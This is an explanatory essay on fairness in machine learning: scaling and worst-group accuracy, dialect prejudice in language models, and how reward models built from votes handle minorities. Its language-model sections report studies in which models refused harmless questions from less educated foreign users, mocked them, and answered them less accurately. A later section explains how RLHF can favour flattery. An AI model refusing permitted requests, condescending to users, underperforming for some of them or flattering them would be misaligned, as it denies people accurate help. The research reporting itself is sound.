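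Replacing a simple model with a flexible one hurts borrowers whose predicted risk rises, such as those with both a low income and a low credit score in the mortgage simulation. Unlike replacing a loan officer with an algorithm, this change doesn't remove an officer's prejudice or personal help.

When a model makes loans available where there were none, the people it refuses are no worse off than before. It can still harm some of those it approves, if they take on debts they cannot repay. An audit that checks only for unfair refusals will miss this harm.

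The fintech audit compares the platform's prices with accurate ones and with those of a model that uses race and gender. It has no figures for the same applicants under an older scorecard or at a bank branch, so it cannot show whether the platform's algorithm left Black borrowers or women better or worse off than before. It doesn't contradict the mortgage simulation, in which average interest rates for Black borrowers rose when one model replaced another. A lender could truthfully report that its software approves more Black applicants than its loan officers did, even if the latest version approves fewer than the previous one.

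## Larger classifiers and the groups they serve worst

The neural networks that classify photographs and text are far larger than credit models, and some have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers can train the same kind of network at many sizes, or on different amounts of data, and measure how each change affects *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy for the group on which the model performs worst.

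Many of these experiments use Waterbirds, a set of images that researchers made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land, so the background predicts the answer well, although it has nothing to do with the species. This is a *spurious correlation*. A model that relies on this shortcut tends to misclassify the few waterbirds shown on land and landbirds shown on water.

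CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has the same problem with people. The model's task is to tell whether someone has blond hair. Most of the blond celebrities are women, so a model can use signs of gender as a shortcut and misclassify blond men. A similar shortcut hurt the ten Reds whose unstable incomes made them look like Blues.

### How a larger model comes to rely on a shortcut

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size on both collections. They gave extra weight to cases from small groups, so that each group counted equally in training. As the models grew, average error on new pictures fell, but error on the worst-served group rose.

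| Worst-group error | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, training pictures | 12.4% | 0% |
| CelebA, new pictures | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, training pictures | 17.7% | 0% |
| Waterbirds, new pictures | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones. They had in effect memorised the training cases instead of learning to recognise blond hair on men.

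To see why, suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. The bird's shape is the real evidence, but a model that relies on it misclassifies 10 per cent of the pictures in every group because some are blurred.

| Rule | Errors, 950 matching pictures | Errors, 50 other pictures | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Go by shape | 95 | 5 | 100 |

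A small model that can learn only one rule will classify by background, because that produces fewer errors. If the 50 unusual pictures get as much total weight as the other 950, the background rule gets about half of the weighted total wrong and the shape rule about a tenth, so the small model will classify by shape instead.

A large model can learn either rule and also memorise the exceptions, using accidental details of each picture. It then makes no training errors, so there are none left for the extra weight to correct. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation, which here is the background rule with its 50 exceptions. The memorised details don't recur in new pictures, so the model classifies those by background. The small weighted model has an error rate of 10 per cent, both overall and for birds on unusual backgrounds. The large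 model's overall error rate is only 5 per cent, but it misclassifies every bird on an unusual background.

Real models use a mixture of cues, so the change is less extreme, but simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support the explanation. When they replaced the shortcut with random noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. Larger models hurt that group only when the minority was small and the shortcut was at least as informative as the real evidence.

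They also proved that the effect can occur in a simplified linear model. When the minority makes up at most about one case in 2,000 and the shortcut is almost free of noise, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst-served group, while a small weighted model can keep that error below a quarter. These conditions are extreme, so the proof does not show that the effect is common.

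The explanation also suggests an odd remedy, discarding most of the majority's data. If the developer keeps only 50 of the 950 matching pictures, the background rule still has 50 exceptions but the shape rule has only 10. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4 per cent of the training pictures. A large model trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the small weighted model trained on everything. Its average error was also slightly lower. When the groups were balanced, making the model larger helped every group. Like other training methods that protect named groups, this one requires the developer to know who belongs to which group.

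### Pretrained models

Most developers do not weight cases by group, often because they lack the data to do so. Sagawa and colleagues found that under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size. The count above suggests that this is because, without the weights, the small model also relies on the background, which leaves less room for a larger model to do worse on that group.

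Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about size in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, which examined several kinds of network under ordinary training. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of their set-ups. Size made little difference for models trained from scratch, but it often helped *pretrained* models, which developers first train on a large general dataset and then adapt to a task.

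On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained 18-layer network with a 152-layer one cut worst-group error by about 18 per cent. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts the other and can use words such as "not" as a shortcut. On CelebA, worst-group error stayed about the same.

The two studies are compatible because only one weighted the groups. Pretraining may matter because it uses many other pictures to teach a network to recognise shapes, and a larger network may learn more from them. If the shape rule were wrong about only 2 per cent of the birds, it would leave 20 exceptions to memorise, and the background rule would lose its advantage. This explanation would fit the results, but Pham and colleagues left the role of pretraining to future research.

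LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, adapted pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Larger models were generally more accurate for the group they served worst, but only if the training data were suitably balanced between the possible answers, such as blond and non-blond. This balancing doesn't require knowing anyone's gender. With suitable balancing, greater size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted their training data perfectly, and by up to 40 points among those that did not.

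Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. It fell most on a dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or Black people.

The right method depended on where the rare cases were. Discarding non-blond people from CelebA kept all the blond men and gave them a larger share of the data, but discarding landbirds from Waterbirds also removed some of the few landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

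### Current image models

Many developers now use vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions on the web. These models can sort pictures into categories that the user describes in words, without further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of them, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

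They measured overall accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of picture, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains artificial pictures of city cars and country cars, with two shortcuts a model can use to guess the type of car: the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Pictures are hardest to classify when both shortcuts point to the wrong answer.

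The last column of the table covers 26 pairs of models that differ only in size.

| Measure | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change from smaller to larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

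On CelebA, larger models did better across the whole collection but had no advantage in the matched pairs. Some of their overall advantage probably comes from other features, such as better training data.

For UrbanCars, the average fall of 4.2 points is weak evidence that larger models do harm, because the larger model was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13. The individual changes are more worrying. In one family of models, moving up a size raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.3 to 82.3 per cent but cut worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 82.4 to 34.4 per cent. In another family, a similar gain on ImageNet came with a rise in worst-group accuracy from 52.8 to 79.2 per cent. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could not have known which upgrade lowered worst-group accuracy.

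Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context agrees with the answer. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on pictures where both shortcuts were right, but at only 0.16 where both were wrong. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy almost equally in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. The pictures show cars in artificial scenes, so the results are better evidence about shortcuts than about any group of people. The study also leaves out proprietary models and the very largest networks.

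A model can also treat groups unequally by attaching certain labels to one group more often than another, which researchers call *skew*. More data can make this worse. *Size ≠ Fairness* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, which uses the same training method on different data. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), expanding OpenCLIP's data from 400 million pictures to 2 billion doubled its gender skew and significantly increased its race skew. The summary also reports that, in tests of offensive labels, larger datasets made models less likely to classify people as animals, but the effect on the label "criminal" depended on the type of network.

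One reason may be that a larger sample of the web contains more pictures of small groups but also more of what other people write about them. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced people's prejudices about which faces look trustworthy. These models fitted their data better, including the prejudices in it.

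Selecting the data carefully may matter as much as collecting more. In the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7 per cent worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in design, so filtering may not account for the whole gap.

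### More records, and records from elsewhere

More data doesn't reliably close gaps in predictions from ordinary records either. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of model on an older and a newer US census survey to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 49,531 | about 1.6 million |
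| Overall accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| White high earners correctly identified | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Black high earners correctly identified | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

Overall accuracy fell, although some later papers cite this as a case where accuracy improved and the gap widened. The prediction task had become harder. In 1994, about 76 per cent of people earned less than $50,000, so a model could reach that accuracy by predicting a low income for everyone. By 2018, the same prediction would have been only 63 per cent accurate.

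The model identified a larger share of high earners in both groups than before, but the share rose less for Black high earners than for White ones. The surveys are also 24 years apart, and incomes changed a great deal between them. The comparison is good evidence that a large dataset can leave a wide gap between groups, but it cannot isolate the effect of dataset size.

Hospitals often enlarge their datasets by adding records from other hospitals. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied how this affects models that predict which intensive care patients will die, using records from 12 US hospitals. They started with 1,500 patients from one hospital, added patients from others, and tested the models on 400 more patients from the first hospital. The added records provided more cases but also introduced differences in patients and record-keeping. Adding the same hospital's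 records raised the AUC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

To choose better additions to the training data, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and treated the hospitals as similar if the classifier could not do so reliably. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals improved overall performance in both of their case studies. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 58 to 83 per cent at one hospital but fell from 75 to 50 per cent at the other, even though the AUC there rose from 0.842 to 0.855.

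Shen and colleagues think the fall at the second hospital is probably due to small samples, so it may not be a case of a better model leaving a group worse off. The share of Black patients ranged from 1 to 53 per cent across the 12 hospitals, so a test set of 400 could contain only about four Black patients, too few to tell whether the new data harmed them.

### When a group gains from better representation

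If a model does badly for a small group, the obvious remedy is to collect more data from that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested when this works in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They further trained models that had already learned a task, using a fixed number of cases and varying one group's share of them from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The tasks were finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting skin lesions and identifying toxic comments.

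Some groups did equally well whatever their share of the training data. The chest X-ray model was as accurate for old people when its further training included none of them as when it included only them. Results for other groups depended heavily on their share, and the steepest trend was a gain of 14 percentage points as a group went from none of the data to all of it. The skin model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source.

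Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit: that the group had been rare in the original data, that the model had started out worse for it, or that the condition was unusually common or rare in it.

The difference between the model's internal representations of the groups did predict the benefit. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers before it makes its prediction. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the model learns from men carries over to women. Otherwise, it has to learn about each group separately.

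Alloula and colleagues measured the difference on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. They proved that when it is at most ε for each diagnosis and the lists stay fixed during further training, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by no more than

2ε + the change in overall accuracy

With a difference of 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, for example, a group could gain or lose at most four percentage points.

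They then applied the measure to two large medical models, each trained on more than a million images. It indicated that the angle of the X-ray and the type of procedure would matter more than patients' race or gender. Balancing the data by race or gender made little difference, while balancing by angle or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by 2 to 3 points.

A hospital with limited money might therefore do more for its worst-served patients by collecting X-rays from unusual angles than by balancing the numbers of men and women. But the study compared only two groups at a time, such as white and non-white patients. A small ethnic group among the non-white patients could still benefit from more data about it.

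### When scale helps the worst-served group

Ding and colleagues distinguish tasks where the answer is in the data from tasks where it depends partly on chance. A clear photograph contains enough information to identify a bird, so a good enough model could bring the error close to zero for every group. They cite IBM, which collected more varied training images after researchers found that commercial face analysis was much less accurate for darker-skinned women. IBM reported that the error for these women fell to a tenth of its previous level.

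Income and loan default depend partly on chance, so a better model can reduce errors for every group and still leave some groups, such as people with little credit history, with higher error rates than others.

For ordinary records, a more flexible method seems unlikely to raise the worst-served group's error through memorisation. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, including ones on income, credit and reoffending. Tree-based methods such as XGBoost matched or beat the others, including methods designed to protect groups, on both overall and worst-group accuracy. The study compared types of model rather than sizes, but its results fit the lending studies in which XGBoost ranked minority borrowers more accurately than older methods did.

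With images and text, the risk to the worst-served group is greatest when a shortcut is more reliable than the real evidence and the exceptions are few enough to memorise. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change this. In the bird example, the background rule would then have 500 exceptions and the shape rule 1,000, so the model would still rely on the background. Scaling up is more likely to help the worst-served group when pretraining has already taught the model to recognise the real evidence, or when the added data include many cases where the shortcut fails.

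## Language models that answer some users less well

A *language model* predicts the next words of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A credit model receives a fixed list of variables about each person, but a language model responds to anything in a message, including the writer's grammar, spelling and remarks about themselves. The writer's dialect can therefore reveal their likely race or nationality even if the message mentions neither, much as permitted variables can partly reveal a borrower's race to a lender.

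If an employer or landlord uses a language model to assess applicants, it may rate some of them lower because of how they write. A model may also give some people worse answers when they ask it questions themselves.

### The same meaning in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English. The dialect has its own consistent rules, such as using an unchanging "be" for something that happens regularly.

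They adapted the *matched guise* technique, in which sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. In place of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They inserted each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Both versions have the same meaning and neither mentions race, so any consistent difference in these probabilities must come from the dialect.

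The models associated African American English with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that people had reported in a series of studies going back to 1933.

The models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. They linked the dialect most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent if it was in Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and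 22.8 per cent for Standard American English.

No court would decide a case this way, so these figures are evidence of prejudice in the models, not a forecast of real sentencing. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results.

### Why tests of open bias recorded an improvement

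Hofmann and colleagues also measured open prejudice by asking the models directly about African Americans. Larger models expressed less of it than smaller ones and predicted text in African American English better. But their hidden prejudice, measured with the matched tweets, was stronger. A speaker of the dialect could therefore expect a larger model to understand them better but judge them more harshly.

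Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings, did not remove the hidden prejudice either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which added this training. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives each model chose, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
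|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging the author of a text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row shows what a test of open bias measures, and GPT-3.5 did much better on it. The small change in the second row could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues write at one point that models trained with human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison supports only the claim that the training failed to reduce it.

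They suggest that developers know about open racism and remove it when filtering the training text and collecting feedback. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Developers who test only for open racism would not notice the omission.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found a similar divergence across generations of OpenAI's models. It compared bias in the models' answers to direct questions (open bias) with bias in their decisions when they played people from different groups (hidden bias). Between GPT-3 and GPT-4-turbo, the number of cases with significant open bias fell from all 12 to none, while the number with significant hidden bias rose from 2 to 9. This is weaker evidence about how models treat users, because a model that plays characters more skilfully may also reproduce real differences between groups.

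### Dialect prejudice in newer models

The pattern that Hofmann and colleagues found persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models read short texts in which people introduced themselves, and answered yes-or-no questions about them. In one experiment only the name changed, and in the other only the dialect.

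When asked whether a person was hireable, the language models answered "yes" 3 percentage points more often on average if the text had a typical Black name instead of a typical white one, but 31 points less often if it was in African American English instead of Standard American English. All 19 models showed both the rise and the fall. A company that checked its hiring software by swapping names would conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants.

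Some of the other gaps are harder to interpret. The models were 77 points less likely to call the tone professional when the text was in African American English, and many human readers might agree that an informal text sounds less professional. But an informal tone cannot justify the 18-point fall in how often the models called the writer intelligent. Törnberg also wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to 15 standard texts, so they may contain more dialect features than real job applications do.

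The models received these texts in batches that mixed the two dialects, which may have enlarged the gaps. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) found more bias when models judged tweets in the two dialects together than separately. Further training to treat both dialects alike reduced the average bias for some traits in separate judgements, but the improvement did not hold consistently in direct comparisons. Employers choose between applicants, so testing a model on one application at a time could miss much of the problem.

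Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found smaller effects in ten models whose developers have made them available to download. They asked how each model would describe someone as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and scored each adjective by

q = log(probability after the dialect version) − log(probability after the standard version)

A q of 0 means the dialect makes no difference. For negative adjectives, q averaged 0.154 for African American English and 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin, so these words were about 17 and 13 per cent more probable. These averages are only modestly larger than the changes Abdullah and Orji produced with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue.

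The consistency of the results is better evidence than their size. All ten models linked African American English to more negative words for roommates. Nigerian Standard English, the educated variety, was linked to fewer negative words than Standard American English, so the models were not penalising all unfamiliar English or every sign that a writer was Nigerian.

### The same question from different people

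In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B. The questions included 1,000 on school-level science from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Before each question, they placed either a short biography of the person asking or no biography.

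The people in the biographies differed in education, country and command of English. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling, wrote in broken English and liked fishing and old cars.

Alexei differs from the neuroscientist in many ways at once, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and similar language. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures.

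| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
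| Llama, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

GPT-4 and Claude differed in accuracy by less than one point on the science questions when given no user biography, but by 26 points when given the biography of the less educated Iranian. Someone choosing between the models by overall accuracy would not have seen the larger gap.

Claude's losses were largest for users who were both less educated and foreign. GPT-4's losses were small in this comparison, but in others it did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Llama's results do not fit the description "targeted", because it did much worse on the science questions with any of these biographies, including the educated American's, and did best on TruthfulQA for the less educated Iranian. The extra text may have interfered with its answers to the science questions.

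Claude's refusals followed the same pattern as its accuracy. It refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions without a biography. The rates were 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans and 3.8 per cent for educated foreigners, so neither trait raised refusals much by itself. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone.

In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about nuclear bombs when the prompt included no biography of the user. When the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also refused to tell a user described as a less educated Iranian when ovulation usually occurs.

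Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the models' refusals and found that 43.7 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, compared with under 1 per cent for educated users and for the other models. Some of Claude's refusals imitated broken English. Condescending or mocking refusals made up a few per cent of all Claude's replies to less educated users.

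These comparisons are all between users of the same model, so they do not show whether an earlier model served any of them better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024, and the models' developers have since released several newer generations.

### Invented biographies and real users

Few people include a paragraph about their village when they ask a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is unusual. They also acknowledge that the biographies, many of which a language model wrote, may exaggerate stereotypes. But chatbots increasingly have background information about their users anyway. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, stores details about users and uses them in later conversations.

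Later studies with invented users found some of the same problems. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested three Claude models and found that they answered factual questions less accurately when the user seemed sceptical, credulous or hostile than when the user was not described. The models often lectured credulous users patronisingly, and in many cases gave them less accurate answers than they gave sceptical users.

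Stating an identity can affect a model's answers differently from writing in a dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. When a user said he was Black, the models refused more often, and their completions were less similar to the original text. When the request was in African American English instead, they almost never refused, and their completions were closer to the original but more negative in tone. This is good evidence that the two signals can have different effects, but the study used only one wording for each dialect, so it is weak evidence about how the models treat real speakers.

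*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) offers a better reply to the objection, since it uses no biographies. The study started with real requests that people had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. A language model translated Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, and 34 models answered a sample of 5,000 versions. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

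Zhou and colleagues rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, organisation, and spelling and punctuation. An extra point on one quality raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14, while making the model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The answer to a request rated 1 on the most influential quality would therefore score about 0.42 lower than the answer to a request rated 4, a difference twice as large as the gain from making the model ten times larger.

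Some of this effect may be legitimate, because a vague request gives the model less to work with, and how fully a request developed its ideas was one of the most influential qualities. But spelling and punctuation mattered about as much, and correcting them adds little information. The scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). The requests came from real people, but a model wrote the less fluent versions, so they may not contain the mistakes real learners make.

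### When it is right to adapt an answer

Giving different users different answers is not always a fault. A good teacher explains photosynthesis differently to a child and to a botanist, and a chatbot may be right to use shorter sentences for someone who struggles with English, or to leave out technical terms a user is unlikely to know.

This does not excuse the losses in accuracy that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Their multiple-choice questions each had one correct option, regardless of who was asking. A model could explain that option more simply to Alexei, but nothing about Alexei justifies choosing a different one. Safety sometimes justifies refusing to answer, but telling a less educated adult about ovulation does not seem dangerous.

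Adapting to users can also make a model's answers worse when the facts are correct. Zhou and colleagues found that the models reflected users' weaker organisation and vocabulary, though not their spelling mistakes. Such a model can fail someone who asks for help with a job application because they write English poorly, since they want a letter that is better than their own.

Users disagree about whether a chatbot should imitate their dialect. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate replies to letters and messages in their own variety. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT responded "like people like me", while a speaker of African American English was disturbed by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect. If users could choose a style, developers would not have to guess which of them want their dialect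 imitated.

### Better answers and narrower gaps

A gap between groups can narrow because the worse-served group gains or because everyone else loses. Fleisig and colleagues found an example of the second when they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, instructing both models to match the style of the message. For speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties of English, such as Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English, ratings of how well the model understood them rose by 10 per cent, but ratings of how much it stereotyped them rose by 14 per cent. For speakers of standard American and British English, the stereotyping ratings rose by 39 per cent, so the gap shrank even though stereotyping ratings worsened for both groups.

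Performance in languages other than English is a better example of progress. In 2024, OpenAI published a *system card* for GPT-4o, a report on how it tested the model. OpenAI reported that reading comprehension and reasoning had improved in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and that the gap between these languages and English had narrowed.

| Change of model | Measure | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
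|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger models | Hidden prejudice against African American English | Worse | Wider |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | Hidden prejudice against African American English | No clear change | No clear change |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Understanding of less prestigious varieties of English | Better | About the same |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Stereotyping of their speakers | Worse | Narrower |
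| Earlier models to GPT-4o | Performance in five African languages | Better | Narrower |

Models have become better at understanding people who don't write standard English, but not reliably fairer in how they judge or portray them. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models increasingly understand dialects but still write in standard, mostly American English. Even advanced models often cannot tell which variety of English someone is using, and *DialectLLM* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 struggled with this. A reader can follow a letter from Lagos without realising that the writer is Nigerian, so the paper goes too far when it argues that a model that struggles to identify the variety cannot reliably understand the request.

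Accuracy figures for dialects can also mislead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reworded exam questions in other varieties of English and reported lower accuracy in every case. But its main comparison includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. The standard English score is therefore automatically 100 per cent, and the other scores would be lower even if rewording changed some answers at random. A fair comparison also has to count the questions that the model got right only in the dialect.

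Language models still answer less well in some languages than in others, though the gaps have narrowed. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) tested the Llama 3.1 models on 54 school-level questions and found poorer answers outside English. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models that answered questions about American culture accurately did much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture asked in Amharic.

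*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that language models were less accurate when a question used a measurement system other than their default. Reasoning step by step before answering helped, but it requires more computation, so users of other systems may wait longer or pay more for a correct answer.

System cards for newer models give very high average scores on multilingual tests, but these averages could hide a very low score in one language. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives averages of 93.2, 92.9 and 90.5 per cent on three multilingual tests, according to an online discussion of the document.

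Even separate figures for every language would not reveal the losses that Hofmann and Poole-Dayan and their colleagues found, because those studies used only English. To find them, a developer would have to ask each new model and its predecessor the same questions in several dialects and with different information about the user, and publish the results for each group.

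## Training on average approval when a few users are harmed

Training on human feedback did little to change GPT-3.5's hidden prejudice against African American English. Such training can also cause new harms, because developers usually combine many people's judgements into a single score. If most people slightly like an answer that badly hurts a few, a model can score higher by giving that answer even though its users become worse off on average.

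### From votes to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

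Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer a has the score r(a) and answer b has the score r(b), then

probability that a person chooses a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With only two answers, the solution is simple. If a wins a share p of the comparisons,

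r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula suits a single person whose choices are slightly inconsistent. When many people are choosing, a 90 per cent win rate for response A could mean that everyone chooses it nine times out of ten, or that nine people in ten always choose it and the tenth never does. The reward model scores A above the alternative by the same margin in both cases.

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a user's business plan with flattery or a plain assessment. Flattery leaves 90 per cent of users 1 unit better off, because they enjoy it and then ignore it. It leaves the other 10 per cent 20 units worse off, because they act on it and lose their savings. Each user votes for the answer that is better for them.

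average change in welfare = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

lead in reward = log(0.9 / 0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.2

Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards flattery, although flattery makes users worse off on average. The lead would still be 2.2 if each user in the minority lost 1,000 units, because votes don't measure how much each user gains or loses.

### Hidden differences between voters

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which answers people compare. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied *hidden context*, which is anything that influences a vote but is not among the reward model's inputs, such as the voter's income. They proved that with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers.

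Suppose a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The richer students gain a little, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and voters who always choose the answer they value more. Under these assumptions, the majority's preference does not always win. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

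| Answer | Share won against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most people prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting. Here the failure helps the 40 people for whom A is the worst answer. But if the developer had compared only A and B, A would have won. How a minority fares can therefore depend on whether the comparison includes a third answer that nobody wants and the chatbot will never give.

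Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified conditions under which the reward model ranks answers correctly by average welfare. Roughly, the hidden differences have to behave like random noise of equal size for every answer. The flattery example violates this condition because one answer causes a large loss for a particular group.

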